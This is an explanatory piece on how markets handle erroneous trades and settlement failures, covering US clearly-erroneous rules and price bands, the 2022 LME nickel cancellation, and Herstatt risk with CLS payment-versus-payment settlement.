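The buyers have differed from one currency crash to another. Hedge funds and small investors bought dollars after the yen jumped in March 2011, and companies and long-term investors did so when the dollar dropped in March 2015. But many institutions told the central banks that they were content to have stayed out of sterling at its lowest prices, even though buying would probably have made them money. Some had less experienced staff on duty that night, with lower limits on the risks they could take.

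Buyers also need an estimate of value that does not depend on the last price. Without one, a price 9 per cent lower is as likely to look like bad news as a bargain. A Treasury note's future payments are known, and traders can compare its price with the futures price, which normally follows within about five milliseconds. Sterling dealers could no longer make a similar comparison when futures trading stopped. In August 2015, funds were harder to value while trading in some of the shares they held was paused. Two AI agents negotiating a one-off contract may have no outside price to compare with, and no other buyers to correct them if they agree on a bad price.

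Finally, both the market and the people in it need time to respond. During the 2011 yen crash, retail brokers' systems were down for their daily break, so customers could not add collateral or close positions themselves. The brokers' software then closed positions automatically at bad prices, leaving those customers with no positions that could recover. In the sterling crash, dealers that withdrew stayed out for between two and 30 minutes, and many could not restart their trading programs until a manager approved it.

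## How an exchange cancels a trade

A trader who buys during a crash doesn't know whether the price will recover, and may not know whether the purchase will stand either. On US stock exchanges, that depends on rules about "clearly erroneous" trades, which are trades with an obvious mistake in the price, the number of shares or the security. The exchanges have rewritten these rules several times since 2010 and now follow much the same procedure. A typical version is NYSE's *Rule 7.10. Clearly Erroneous Executions*. (NYSE is the New York Stock Exchange.)

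### From complaint to ruling

Suppose a warrant, a right to buy a company's shares at a set price, has been trading at $10. At 10:00 a.m. a broker sells some by mistake at $8. The broker has until 10:30 to send the exchange a written request for review, with the details of the trade and why the broker thinks it was an error. Only member firms can make this request, so an investor has to get her broker to act in time.

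An exchange official then compares the price with a reference price, normally the last sale before the disputed one. The sale at $8 was 20 per cent below the reference price of $10, and the threshold for a security at that price is 10 per cent, so the official declares the trade void. The official generally rules within 30 minutes of the complaint, and at the latest before regular trading starts the next day. The buyer's firm then has 30 minutes to appeal to a panel of the exchange's chief regulatory officer and representatives of two member firms with no connection to the trade. If the appeal fails, the firm pays $500 but can still take the dispute to arbitration.

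The buyer may therefore wait an hour to learn whether he owns the warrants, and longer if somebody appeals. Officials can also start a review without a complaint. When several exchanges rule jointly because a large number of trades are in doubt, nobody can appeal the ruling.

The threshold and the deadline stop traders from using the procedure to escape ordinary losses. Without them, a trader could buy, wait, and report an "error" only if the price fell. In June 2010 Nasdaq fined 20 firms $10,000 each for weak safeguards against erroneous orders and frivolous complaints, according to Bloomberg Law's *Clearly Erroneous Trades, Circuit Breakers, and Related Developments* (2011).

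A strict deadline can also stop an exchange from correcting a real mistake. That same month, several brokerages' accounts received ten times too many preferred shares in the bank US Bancorp. For three days the shares traded at around $80 when they should have traded at around $800. NYSE missed its deadline for acting, and on 23 July it announced that the trades would stand. Four days later it reinterpreted its rule and said it would void them, more than a month after they should have settled.

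The current rule covers mistakes that last several days, but it bars the exchange from voiding a trade that has reached its settlement date. Since May 2024, US share trades have settled on the next business day, so the exchange would be unable to void most of the trades in a three-day mistake by the time anyone noticed it.

### How wrong the price must be

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) uses the same thresholds in *11892. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities*, which covers trades that firms make outside the exchanges. These thresholds have applied in this form since October 2022.

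| Reference price, or size of the event | Regular hours, for securities without price bands | NYSE's early session |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $25 | 10% | 20% |
| $25.01 to $50 | 5% | 10% |
| Over $50 | 3% | 6% |
| 5 to 19 securities within five minutes | 10% | 10% |
| 20 or more securities within five minutes | 30% | 30% |

As in May 2010, the threshold is higher when more securities are involved. The exchanges accept this because cancelling many trades leaves many people unsure what they own. In September 2010, they adopted a common way of handling these large events. If the threshold in May had been 30 per cent instead of 60, the investor who sold Accenture at $17 would have got his shares back, as would anyone else who sold at $28 or less.

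### Blocking the trade instead

Today the sale at $17 would probably not happen. During regular hours, most shares can trade only within price bands, which exchanges introduced in 2013. The bands lie a set percentage above and below the average price over the previous five minutes, as the SEC's *Order Instituting Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2026) explains. If a share averages $20 and the percentage is 10, nobody can sell it for less than $18. If quotes stay at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses.

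For nearly a decade, an exchange could void a trade that the bands had allowed. In 2022 the exchanges largely ended this. NYSE National, one of NYSE's sister exchanges, explained why in a filing that the SEC published as *Self-Regulatory Organizations; NYSE National, Inc.; Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness* (2022). It argued that preventing a bad trade may protect investors better than voiding it afterwards, and that traders wanted certainty that a trade within the bands would stand.

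Cancellation remains a backstop for securities that have no bands, such as warrants, and for times when the bands fail or are calculated from the wrong price. In one of the filing's examples, a company whose shares closed at $5 merges every ten shares into one, so each new share should be worth $50. Trading opens at $5 by mistake, and the computers set bands at $4.50 and $5.50. Any sale within those bands is about 90 per cent below the correct price. An official can then use $50 as the reference price and void the sales.

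The drawback of this certainty is that an investor who sells near the bottom of a band has no remedy, even if the share recovers a minute later. The bands also move with the five-minute average rather than setting a floor for the day, so a share can still fall a long way in steps.

### Futures: ranges where trades always stand

Futures exchanges made a similar promise earlier. Most set a no-bust range, a band around the prevailing price within which they will not normally cancel a trade, even one made by mistake. They may cancel a trade outside the range, but don't have to. *FIA issues best-practice error trade recommendations* describes how the Futures Industry Association, a trade body, urged exchanges to adopt such ranges after an error involving about 5,000 contracts at the European exchange Eurex. Finextra's *FIA publishes error trade guidelines* (2002) dates the recommendations to July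 2002.

A year later, small-sized Dow futures fell from 9,058 to 8,474 at the Chicago Board of Trade. The exchange applied a 40-point range and voided trades in the September contract below 9,018, but let trades just above that price stand. IOSCO's *Policies on Error Trades* (2005), a consultation paper by the international body of securities regulators, describes this case and another from the same month. In the second case, a chain of stop orders sent the E-mini down sharply, and the Chicago Mercantile Exchange voided about 600 trades. The following month, that exchange introduced Stop Logic, the pause that halted the E-mini's fall in 2010.

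Some exchanges adjust the price of an erroneous trade instead of voiding it. A buyer who paid far too little then has to pay more but keeps the contract. Keeping it matters if he has already sold something else, counting on owning the contract.

### Three failures under the rules

Cancellation did little for Knight Capital in August 2012, when its faulty software traded about 400 million shares in about 150 stocks. The rules adopted in September 2010 set a 30 per cent threshold for an event that broad, and NYSE voided trades in only six stocks. Knight bore the losses on the rest.

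A loss of $460 million spread over 400 million shares is a little over a dollar a share. Few of the trades looked absurd individually, but there were enough of them to ruin the firm. Price bands don't prevent this kind of loss either, because they limit the price of each trade and not the total that a firm can lose. An AI agent that overpaid by 2 per cent on each of 100,000 purchases would pass both the cancellation test and the price bands.

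**The NYSE opening, January 2023.** NYSE normally opens trading in each share with an auction, which gathers the waiting orders and sets one price for them. On the evening of 23 January, staff meant to shut down a backup trading system after maintenance, but sent the commands to the main system, which was already off. The backup stayed on and sent blank quotes for 2,824 securities. Because of those quotes, the main system treated the next morning's auctions as already done and went straight to ordinary trading.

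The first trades had no price bands, because the computers calculate the day's first bands from the opening trade. One company's share price swung by over 27 per cent within milliseconds. Trading paused in 84 securities, some of which had bands calculated from a bad first price. At 9:48 a.m. NYSE announced that all systems were operational, but staff did not discover the missing auctions until about 10:09.

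NYSE then acted without waiting for complaints. According to its statement, reprinted in Markets Media's *Resolution of NYSE Opening Auctions Technical Issue* (2023), it voided a trade if the trade took place after 9:30 but before the exchange received the bands, and if the price was further from the reference price than the bands would have allowed. About 4,341 trades in 251 securities met both conditions. NYSE also marked about 1,369 trades as aberrant, which kept them out of the day's official high and low prices.

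A smaller exchange, MIAX Pearl, reviewed its own trades from those first moments and let all of them stand, with no right of appeal, according to Mondo Visione's *MIAX Pearl Equities Clearly Erroneous Execution Review Of Multiple Trades* (2023). Two investors who sold at the same moment may therefore have had different results depending on which exchange their brokers sent the orders to.

Voiding trades did not undo all the damage. NYSE paid its members over $5.77 million for trading losses, and the SEC fined it $9 million in March 2026.

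On 3 June 2024, a software change in the system that publishes price bands went wrong. About 40 stocks stopped trading by mistake, and about a dozen trades in Berkshire Hathaway's Class A shares went through at $185.10. Bradham, Doherty and Reinicke (2024) reported in *An apparent NYSE malfunction caused Berkshire Hathaway stock to plunge 99%* that the shares had closed at $627,400 the Friday before. Fortune (2024) calculated that, at $185.10 a share, $925 bought stock worth over $3 million.

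NYSE voided all trades made between 9:50 and 9:51 at or below $603,718.30, about 3 per cent under the price just before the fault. That margin is in line with the threshold for shares over $50. The decision probably surprised nobody. A veteran of the trading floor told Bradham and colleagues that he assumed the exchange would cancel the bad trades.

The larger loss came from trades that were not cancelled. While trading in Berkshire was halted, some customers of the brokerage Interactive Brokers ordered shares at whatever price was available, presumably hoping for $185, though purchases at that price would have been cancelled anyway. Trading resumed at $648,000, and within 98 seconds the price rose to $741,971, which some of the customers paid.

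Interactive Brokers asked NYSE and other exchanges to void the purchases, but they declined that evening. The firm took over many of the trades from its customers and claimed compensation from NYSE, which refused. Interactive Brokers (2024) put its loss at about $48 million, including losses on hedges. This account comes from one side of the dispute, and the firm blamed NYSE for reopening trading in the share without dealing with the accumulated buy orders. But its customers had also agreed to pay any price, and an exchange that voided their trades would give others less reason to set a price limit.

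### The case for cancelling

IOSCO's main argument for cancelling trades is that a wrong price harms people who had no part in the trade. Exchanges publish prices at once, and other traders act on them. A wrong price can set off stop orders, trigger demands for collateral and distort the value of a fund. In May 2001 a dealer in London entered orders worth nearly £300 million when he apparently meant about £3 million, and the FTSE 100 fell by almost 2.5 per cent during the closing auction.

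Cancellation removes the false price from the record, but it works well only if it is fast. If the false price triggered a stop order, that order has already executed, and cancelling the original trade does not automatically cancel the resulting one. The Futures Industry Association therefore wanted exchanges to specify in advance which dependent trades they would also cancel.

IOSCO also recognises a case for letting erroneous trades stand, because traders can then rely on their purchases and firms have a reason to check their orders. It leaves each exchange to weigh these benefits against those of cancelling, but wants the policy to be predictable, because traders who don't know the rules may add to volatility while prices are already going wrong.

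### When a bargain is a bad bet

That danger is clearest for a trader who buys during a fall and immediately hedges. He buys a share at P and sells a closely matched asset at H, so that he no longer depends on what the market does next. The value of both then returns to V. If his purchase stands, he gains H − P. If the exchange voids it, he still has to buy back the asset he sold at H, now at V, and loses V − H.

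Let q be the chance that the exchange cancels. He breaks even when the expected gain equals the expected loss:

(1 − q)(H − P) = q(V − H)

q = (H − P) / (V − P)

Suppose the share is worth 100 and he can hedge at 90.

| Price paid | Gain if the trade stands | Loss if it is voided | Break-even chance of cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 5 | 10 | 33% |
| 70 | 20 | 10 | 67% |
| 45 | 45 | 10 | 82% |

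If he thinks there is a 50% chance of cancellation, he loses 2.5 on average by buying at 85 and earns 17.5 by buying at 45, so he does better to wait. But buyers at 85 are the ones who could stop the fall before it triggers other people's stop orders.

A buyer at 45 would normally expect a higher chance of cancellation than a buyer at 85, which reduces the advantage of waiting. But when the threshold is unknown, even a modest chance of cancellation is enough to deter the early buyer. Early buyers faced that uncertainty in May 2010. Announcing the threshold beforehand removes this problem for anyone who buys at a price that won't be cancelled.

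The calculation applies only to traders who hedge. An investor who buys at 85 and keeps the share misses a profit of 15 if the exchange cancels, but loses no money. A trader could also wait to hedge until the deadline for complaints has passed, if he can bear half an hour or more of risk in a crashing market.

The hedger loses less if the exchange adjusts the price of his purchase instead of voiding it. Suppose the exchange raises the price from 45 to 95. He has then bought at 95 and sold at 90, so he loses 5 instead of 10. The difference grows if the market keeps rising before the ruling. With the share at 120, a voided purchase would cost him 30, and an adjusted one would still cost him 5.

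### Two proposals from the critics

A faulty program at Goldman Sachs made a large number of options trades at bad prices, which an options exchange then reversed at its own discretion. In response, the Shadow Financial Regulatory Committee, an independent group made up mostly of academics, opposed cancelling trades after the fact in *Breaking Bad Trades* (2013). It warned that cancelling a trader's purchase can leave the trader holding only the hedge, and argued that ambiguity about whether trades will stand makes people less willing to "step up to the plate" in a crisis.

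The committee overstated its other example when it wrote that trades from the 2010 crash had remained in doubt for weeks. The exchanges had begun cancelling them on the evening of the crash.

The committee wanted price bands for as many kinds of asset as possible, but it acknowledged their drawbacks. Bands slow the market's response to real news, and in a rarely traded security they may be based on an out-of-date price. They can also let one half of a paired trade through while blocking the other. The committee therefore proposed letting traders mark an order as exempt from the bands and accept the consequences.

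Shortly after the 2010 crash, the economist Donald Marron suggested a compromise in The Christian Science Monitor's *Why Nasdaq and NYSE should only cancel 90 percent of 'erroneous' trades*. He borrowed the idea from health insurance, where patients pay part of each bill so that they have a reason to be careful. If a trader sold 100,000 shares at an absurd price, the exchange would return 90,000 and let the buyer keep 10,000. The seller would lose some money for being careless, and the buyer would earn some for being in the market. The investor who sold 100 Accenture shares for a penny each would lose ten of them, worth about $400.

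Marron's rule would mostly benefit people who buy at extreme prices. If 90 per cent of a trade were cancelled, a hedged buyer who paid 1 for a share worth 100 would earn 8.9 on the tenth he kept and lose 9 on the rest, for a net loss of 0.1. A hedged buyer who paid 85 would still lose 8.5, compared with 10 under full cancellation. He would gain far more from knowing in advance that a purchase at 85 stands.

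## The cancelled nickel trades of March 2022

On 8 March 2022 the London Metal Exchange (LME) cancelled all of that morning's nickel trades, worth about $12 billion, because it expected some of its members to default within hours. In May 2010 US exchanges had cancelled trades in only $212 million of shares, after prices had already recovered. Of all trade cancellations, the LME's is the most likely to have protected a market from lasting damage.

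The nickel spike was not an upward flash crash, because the traders meant to trade at the prices they agreed and the price did not return to its old level within minutes. It fell by about a fifth in the 25 minutes after its peak, but was still around 60 per cent above the previous evening's level when the exchange stopped trading. The market then stayed shut for eight days, so nobody knows whether the price would have fallen back to its old level by itself.

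### Why the sellers needed cash

According to *Central Clearing and Trade Cancellation* (Heilbron, 2024), a working paper for the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research, Tsingshan, a Chinese producer of nickel alloy and stainless steel, began selling large amounts of nickel for future delivery in December 2021. By March it had sold between 100,000 and 300,000 tonnes at $18,000 to $19,000 a tonne, possibly five times as much nickel as the LME held for settlement. This was a short position, which loses money when the price rises. Tsingshan could not settle its contracts by delivering its own nickel, because the LME did not accept that grade.

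Russia supplies about 12 per cent of the world's nickel. After it invaded Ukraine on 24 February, traders feared that sanctions would cut off this supply, and the price rose.

A short seller has to cover such losses long before the delivery date. Suppose a producer has sold 1,000 tonnes at $19,000 a tonne. When the price reaches $50,000, the producer has lost $31 million on the position, and the clearing house demands that sum at once in a margin call. The producer's own nickel has also risen in value, but the producer can't use unfinished metal to meet a call due within the hour. If it can't find the cash, it has to buy 1,000 tonnes to close the position. That purchase pushes the price up further and increases every other short seller's margin call, a process traders call a short squeeze.

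The clearing house, LME Clear, collects margin from about 45 clearing members, mostly banks and brokers, which collect it from their clients. If a client doesn't pay, the member still owes the clearing house. If the member doesn't pay either, the clearing house still owes the traders on the winning side.

LME Clear could not see the whole risk. Only about a fifth of Tsingshan's position was on the exchange, and the rest was in private contracts with banks. Other traders were short too, and a review by the consultancy Oliver Wyman found that the ten largest short positions were each spread over five members on average, so a single broker might see only a fraction of what its client owed.

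Two High Court judges, Swift and Bright (2023), later reconstructed the crisis hour by hour in *Elliott Associates v The London Metal Exchange*. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British markets, gave its own account in its *Final Notice* (2025).

| London time | Price per tonne | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March, close | $28,919 | The day's margin calls reach a record $3.5 billion |
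| 7 March, close | About $50,000 | One clearing member has still not paid that morning's call |
| 8 March, 4:49 a.m. | $60,000 | LME staff in Hong Kong switch off the price bands |
| 6:08 | $101,365 | The price peaks |
| 6:16 | Falling | LME Clear freezes margin at the previous day's closing price |
| 7:24 | About $80,000 | Staff calculate that using current prices would mean calling for $19.75 billion by 9:00 |
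| 8:15 | Above $80,000 | The LME suspends nickel trading |
| 12:05 p.m. | No trading | The LME announces the cancellation |

On 7 March three clearing members paid late, and two said they were out of cash. The potential margin call the next morning was almost three times the total LME Clear had demanded on 7 March.

### Four options

The LME's chief executive, Matthew Chamberlain, woke at about 5:30 and decided within some 20 minutes that the market was disorderly. He knew of nothing in the supply of real nickel that could explain the price. At nine o'clock he and at least 24 other executives discussed what to do with the morning's trades. They considered four options:

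- let the trades stand and collect margin at the new prices, which would mean the $19.75 billion call and at least five expected defaults;
- let the trades stand but keep calculating margin at the previous day's closing price;
- adjust the prices of the trades, which they thought unfair because the parties might not have traded at the new prices;
- cancel the trades.

Calculating margin at the old price would have reduced the extra margin demanded from $19.75 billion to $750 million without cancelling any trades. LME Clear's chief executive, Adrian Farnham, refused because he feared that the clearing house would hold too little collateral and that members might still default. Others at the meeting thought it inconsistent to enforce trades at prices that the exchange considered meaningless.

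The shortage of collateral only partly justified cancelling the trades. Under either option, the old short positions needed margin only for a price of about $50,000. Cancelling removed the risk from the new trades, but if nickel was really worth $80,000, closing a failed member's old positions would have cost the clearing house the same whether or not the new trades were cancelled. The evidence that the LME had to limit margin calls is therefore stronger than the evidence that it had to cancel trades.

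Chamberlain also had to choose how far back to go. Nobody at the meeting could say when trading had become disorderly, so he went back to the last point he trusted, the close on 7 March. Under ordinary cancellation rules, an official compares each price with a threshold. Chamberlain used no threshold, so he cancelled trades made at about the previous day's price, soon after the market opened at 1:00 a.m., along with those made at $100,000. Many of the cancelled trades had already cleared.

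### Who gained and who lost

According to press estimates that Heilbron collected, between 5,000 and 9,000 trades were cancelled. The cancellation erased about $1.3 billion in profits for traders on one side and the same amount in losses for those on the other.

Traders who had sold that morning at high prices lost their profits. Elliott, a hedge fund group, said it lost $456 million, and Jane Street, a trading firm, said it lost $15 million. Those who had bought, often to close short positions, no longer had to pay.

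The cancellation also helped short sellers who had not traded that morning, because it reset the price used to calculate margin. The producer with 1,000 tonnes to deliver would have owed $61 million at a price of $80,000 a tonne, but owed $31 million at $50,000. Private contracts linked to the LME price changed in the same way. Tsingshan's total margin bill fell from about $15 billion to between $4.5 billion and $8 billion.

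That was still more than Tsingshan could easily pay. A week later its brokers agreed not to make margin calls or close its positions on the LME for the time being, and a group of lenders gave it emergency credit. The cancellation allowed time to arrange this rescue, but Tsingshan still needed it.

### The defaults that did not happen

When a clearing member defaults, the clearing house sells off the member's positions and covers any loss by drawing on several pools of money in a fixed order. The LME estimated in its court filings that seven members would have defaulted if it had gone ahead with the margin call, causing losses of about $2.6 billion. Heilbron compares that figure with the money available to cover it.

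| Source of money, in order of use | Amount in the LME's scenario |
|---|---|
| Collateral that the defaulting members had deposited | About $1.3 billion |
| Their own contributions to the default fund | Part of the $1.1 billion fund |
| LME Clear's own capital | $22.75 million |
| Other members' contributions to the default fund | The rest of the fund |
| New demands on the surviving members | $220 million still to find |

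LME Clear would then have asked the remaining members for $1.17 billion to cover the shortfall and refill the fund. The LME thought this could cause five more members to default, making twelve in all, and add $170 million in losses.

The LME gave these numbers as a defendant explaining why it had to act. On the morning of the cancellation, its staff expected five initial defaults, and the LME later raised the figure to seven. The second wave of defaults is the least certain part of the estimate. Heilbron points out that it may be too pessimistic to assume the fund would be refilled immediately, since the fund exists partly to spare surviving members from sudden demands.

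Public data make it credible that the failure of one very exposed member could have exhausted LME Clear's default fund. According to LME Clear's disclosures, the largest gap between one account's margin call and the collateral already deposited for it was $2 billion in the first quarter of 2022, or 182 per cent of the default fund. At a group of large clearing houses that Heilbron used for comparison, the equivalent figure had never exceeded 50 per cent. Such a gap becomes a loss only if nobody pays the call, and nearly all members did pay on 7 March.

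The Office of Financial Research's *Risk Spotlight* (2023) found no reported defaults by clearing members or their clients anywhere in 2022. This could mean that the cancellation prevented defaults or that the LME had overestimated the danger. In May 2010, by contrast, every member of CME's clearing house paid on time.

### The lawsuits

Elliott and Jane Street challenged the cancellation by judicial review, a procedure normally used against public bodies. Brick Court Chambers' *Court of Appeal rejects $12 billion challenge to London Metal Exchange* (2024) explains that UK law protects exchanges from ordinary damages claims over their regulatory work. The law makes an exception for human rights claims, so the two firms argued that the LME had unlawfully deprived them of their property.

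The firms also argued that the exchange had exceeded its powers. The LME's rulebook allowed it to "cancel, vary or correct any Agreed Trade or Contract" where it considered this appropriate. The firms wanted the court to limit that power to cases such as errors and malfunctions. Swift and Bright agreed that the LME could use it only in exceptional circumstances, but held that these circumstances were exceptional. They gave weight to both firms being experienced traders who had accepted the rulebook by choosing to trade there. When two companies' AI agents deal directly with each other, the companies have given no third party such a power unless their contract provides for it.

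The firms' most awkward point for the LME was that Chamberlain had not known why the price was rising. He had relied on his knowledge of the market and some searches on his phone, and had not realised that a short squeeze was under way. The judges replied that he didn't need to know the cause, and that he could reasonably call a market disorderly if nothing about physical nickel explained the price. They also accepted that he had no time to consult the people who would lose from the cancellation, who could have told him little he didn't already know.

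The property claims failed for different reasons. Jane Street's trades had cleared, so the judges treated them as property, but held that the LME had lawfully taken them away. Elliott's trades had not fully cleared, and the judges held that they were not yet property.

Elliott lost again in the Court of Appeal, in *Elliott v LME* (2024). This time the judges accepted that its uncleared trades were property, according to the law firm Linklaters' *Where public law and commercial contracts collide*. But Elliott's rights had always been subject to the exchange's power to cancel, so using that power did not infringe them. One judge, Stephen Males, called the price movement "a once in a generation event", as Mining Weekly's *Hedge fund Elliott loses appeal against dismissal of LME nickel lawsuit* reported.

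The courts ruled that the LME was allowed to cancel the trades, but they did not rule on whether cancelling was the best choice. Swift and Bright said they should give considerable latitude to a specialist body making an urgent decision.

### The fine and the new rules

In March 2025 the FCA fined the LME £9.2 million, the first such penalty against a British exchange. The fine was for the exchange's weak controls in the years before the cancellation, not for the cancellation itself.

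The LME had price bands, but its staff treated them as a check for typing errors and faulty algorithms. Staff moved the bands when traders confirmed that they meant to pay more. In the early hours of 8 March, junior staff in Hong Kong switched the bands off, and the price rose from $60,000 to over $101,000 in the next 79 minutes. Senior managers did not learn about the bands until about 9 March, after they had cancelled the trades.

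Swift and Bright thought this made no real difference, because traders could always have phoned to get a rejected trade accepted. The FCA found that the price rose faster than the bands would have allowed if the LME had run them as originally designed. Both can be right, because the bands were useless as the exchange ran them, but firm limits might have stopped the rise well before $100,000 and left far fewer trades to cancel.

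The LME has since introduced daily price limits and made members report large private positions every week. It also kept the nickel market closed during Asian trading hours until March 2023. FOW (2025) reported that the LME was still changing its rules on circuit breakers and large private trades three years after the crisis.

### The case against rescue by cancellation

Chamberlain defended the decision as good for the market as a whole. A member in default could not have traded any metal on the LME, and its failure might have frightened others away. Swift and Bright accepted that preventing this was a proper aim, even though it helped the traders who had been losing.

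Heilbron objects that a central counterparty exists to ensure contracts are performed even if one side fails. Elliott and Jane Street found that their profits could vanish because the other side was close to failing. If traders expect this to happen again, they have less reason to use central clearing.

Cancelling trades may also encourage traders to take the risks that make cancellation necessary, which economists call moral hazard. A trader with a huge position keeps the gains if the price moves in its favour, and may escape part of the losses if they are large enough to threaten the exchange. The nickel cancellations only partly rescued short sellers, though. Even at $50,000 a tonne, a short position of 100,000 tonnes sold at $19,000 had a loss of $3.1 billion.

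The clearing house's own capital is similarly at stake in a default, to give it a reason to check whether members can pay. Cancelling the trades let LME Clear keep that capital. The amount was less than 1 per cent of the estimated losses, so the incentive was probably weak already.

The winners may also be unable to afford to lose their gains. Like the hedged share buyer, a metal dealer could be left with half of a paired trade. If it had bought 1,000 tonnes from a mine at $80,000 a tonne that morning and sold them on the LME, cancelling the sale would leave it with a $30 million loss once the price settled at $50,000, and it might default too. In the nickel case, Heilbron writes, the biggest winners were mostly speculators who could bear the loss, so cancelling did not simply shift the risk of default to others.

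In the following quarter, banks' estimates of LME Clear's chance of default rose by half a percentage point relative to their estimates for other clearing houses. They had been about 1 per cent, which was below average. Nickel trading on the exchange also declined. Neither change can be attributed to the cancellation alone, because the squeeze itself would have made people more cautious.

Heilbron suggests allowing mass cancellation only after the clearing house has lost its own capital, or after part of the default fund has been spent. This would give the clearing house more reason to prevent a crisis. But at least one member would have to default before the exchange could cancel any trades, and the LME most wanted to avoid a first default.

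## Herstatt risk and settlement in which both sides move together

The London Metal Exchange cancelled its nickel trades because it feared that some members could not pay. Markets can limit the damage from such failures by settling trades so that neither side hands over anything unless the other does too. Banks began working towards this after a German bank closed halfway through a day's currency trades.

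### 26 June 1974

*BoE archives reveal little known lesson from the 1974 failure of Herstatt Bank* (Norman, 2015) describes how Bankhaus Herstatt, only the 35th largest bank in Germany, had lost heavily on currency trading. A bank that bought dollars from Herstatt paid German marks during the German working day and received the dollars after New York opened. On 26 June 1974, several banks had already paid their marks when the German authorities closed Herstatt at 3:30 p.m. It was 10:30 a.m. in New York, where Chase Manhattan held Herstatt's dollar account and stopped all payments out of it. The banks could not take back their marks and had to claim their dollars from a failed bank.

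A lawsuit over another payment that day shows how little time there was to stop a payment. Delbrueck, also a German bank, was trading in the other direction, selling dollars to Herstatt for marks. The times below are in New York time, five hours behind Germany, and come from the trial judge, Broderick (1979), in *Delbrueck & Co. v. Manufacturers Hanover Trust Co*.

| New York | Germany | Event |
|---|---|---|
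| 6:00 a.m. | 11:00 a.m. | Herstatt pays Delbrueck 31 million marks |
| 10:34 | 3:34 p.m. | A German news ticker reports the closure |
| 10:35 | 3:35 | Chase freezes Herstatt's account |
| 11:30 | 4:30 | Delbrueck tells its New York bank, Manufacturers Hanover, to stop a payment due the next day |
| 11:36–11:37 | 4:36–4:37 | Manufacturers sends Chase the $12.5 million due that day |
| 12:00 noon | 5:00 | Delbrueck phones to stop the $12.5 million |
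| 2:00 p.m. | 7:00 | Chase refuses to return it |
| About 9:00 | About 2:00 a.m. | Chase credits the money to Herstatt's account |

Delbrueck sued Manufacturers for negligence and lost. Manufacturers had learned of the failure only about six minutes before it sent the money, and Delbrueck's first message had not mentioned that day's payments. The appeal court agreed, and Moore (1979), in *Delbrueck & Co. v. Manufacturers Hanover Trust Company*, held that the transfers became irrevocable when Manufacturers released them and that Chase's entry that evening was only bookkeeping.

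Taking back one payment in an exchange restores the earlier position only if the other payment goes back too. Delbrueck had already received its marks, so if it had got its dollars back, it would have kept both the marks and the dollars at the expense of Herstatt's other creditors.

### A right to recall payments

Over the next few days, New York banks held back payments until they were sure enough money was coming in. Because each bank was waiting for the others, clearing almost stopped, and on two or three days it ran until 1 a.m. From 1 July the New York Clearing House, which ran the payment system, let banks recall a payment until 10 a.m. the next day. A bank could then pay first and take the money back if something went wrong overnight.

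The new right of recall meant that nobody abroad could rely on a payment from New York until the following day. London's clearing banks refused similar conditional payments from continental banks, and their chairman asked New York to abolish it. Dutch bankers also protested. Yet in early July, a New York Federal Reserve official quoted by Norman said that banks were recalling only two or three payments a day. The right still mattered because recipients couldn't know which payments would be recalled.

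It is unclear how much harm the right did. One London bank reported that raising six-month deposits now took half a day instead of five minutes, but it blamed the delay on Herstatt's failure. The Clearing House withdrew the right on 4 November.

### Losing the whole sum or only the difference

Suppose Bank A agrees to sell Bank B €10 million for $11 million. If B fails before either has paid, A keeps its euros and has to find another buyer. If the euro has meanwhile fallen from $1.10 to $1.05, A gets $10.5 million, and the $500,000 it loses is called the replacement cost. If the euro has risen, A gets more than $11 million.

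If B fails after A has paid, A has neither the euros nor the dollars. It loses $11 million, less whatever B's liquidators eventually pay. This is principal risk, and here the potential loss is 22 times as large.

A is at risk from the moment it can no longer cancel its payment by itself until it has the dollars for good. Bankers used to think this period lasted a few hours because of time zones. In 1996 a central bank report found that it usually lasted several days once the banks' own procedures were included, as Banque de France's *Systems operating on a payment versus payment basis* (2018) explains. Even a brief exposure to one trading partner can be many times a bank's capital, according to Mägerle and Maurer's *The Continuous Linked Settlement foreign exchange settlement system (CLS)* (2009).

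### How CLS links two payments

In payment versus payment (PvP), the transfer of one currency becomes final only if the transfer of the other does. The largest PvP system is CLS, which banks set up with encouragement from central banks and opened in 2002. CLS has accounts at the central banks of 18 currencies, and each member bank has an account at CLS that can hold all 18. The trade between A and B goes through four steps (times are Central European).

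1. **Matching.** Both banks send CLS an instruction, and CLS checks that the two agree. Either bank can withdraw its instruction until midnight before the settlement day. From then until 6:30 a.m., both must agree to withdraw. The trade itself remains binding.
2. **Funding.** CLS works out what each bank owes overall in each currency. If A has to pay B €10 million but is due €9 million from other banks, it pays in only €1 million. Banks pay in stages between 7:00 and noon.
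3. **Settlement.** From 7:00 to 9:00, CLS settles the trades one at a time. It moves €10 million from A's account to B's and $11 million from B's account to A's in the same step, and both transfers are final.
4. **Paying out.** CLS sends each bank the currencies in which it has a positive balance.

Settlement can start before all the money has arrived because CLS lets a bank overdraw its account in one currency. The bank's balances across all currencies must add up to at least zero, and its overdrafts must stay within set limits. CLS also values the balances cautiously in case exchange rates move.

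If B fails to pay in, CLS stops paying out to B. At 9:00 CLS rejects any of B's trades that it has not yet settled. A then keeps its euros but lacks dollars it may need that day, and CLS may ask A to pay in more of another currency because A's overall position has changed. PvP therefore removes principal risk but not replacement cost or the risk of running short of cash.

If the trade has already settled, A keeps the dollars. CLS then replaces the dollars that B didn't pay in with dollars from banks that have agreed to swap them for the currencies in B's account. If exchange rates have moved so far that B's balances no longer cover its debt, other members share the loss. According to Banque de France, the most that any one member could have to pay was $30 million.

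CLS's *Principles for Financial Market Infrastructures Disclosure* (2017) states that CLS doesn't guarantee that a trade will settle and doesn't become a party to the trade as a central counterparty would.

PvP lets a bank send its payment without waiting for the other side's, because neither will go through alone. New York's right of recall was also meant to let banks pay without waiting. PvP helps only when two payments are exchanged for each other. It does not cover ordinary payments, such as those that banks delayed in Britain's main large-value system in October 2008, shortly before the government rescued two of the country's largest banks.

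### Three ways to link shares and money

Delivery versus payment (DvP) does the same for securities. In 1992 a committee of central banks identified three models of it. Suppose a broker sells 600 shares for $6,000 and buys 500 of the same shares for $5,000 on the same day.

| Model | Shares | Money | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Move trade by trade | Moves trade by trade, at the same moment | The broker needs the full shares or cash for each trade |
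| 2 | Move trade by trade during the day | The broker receives $1,000 at the end | Sellers part with shares before final payment, so they need a guarantee |
| 3 | The broker delivers 100 shares at the end | The broker receives $1,000 at the end | One member's failure can change what everyone else owes |

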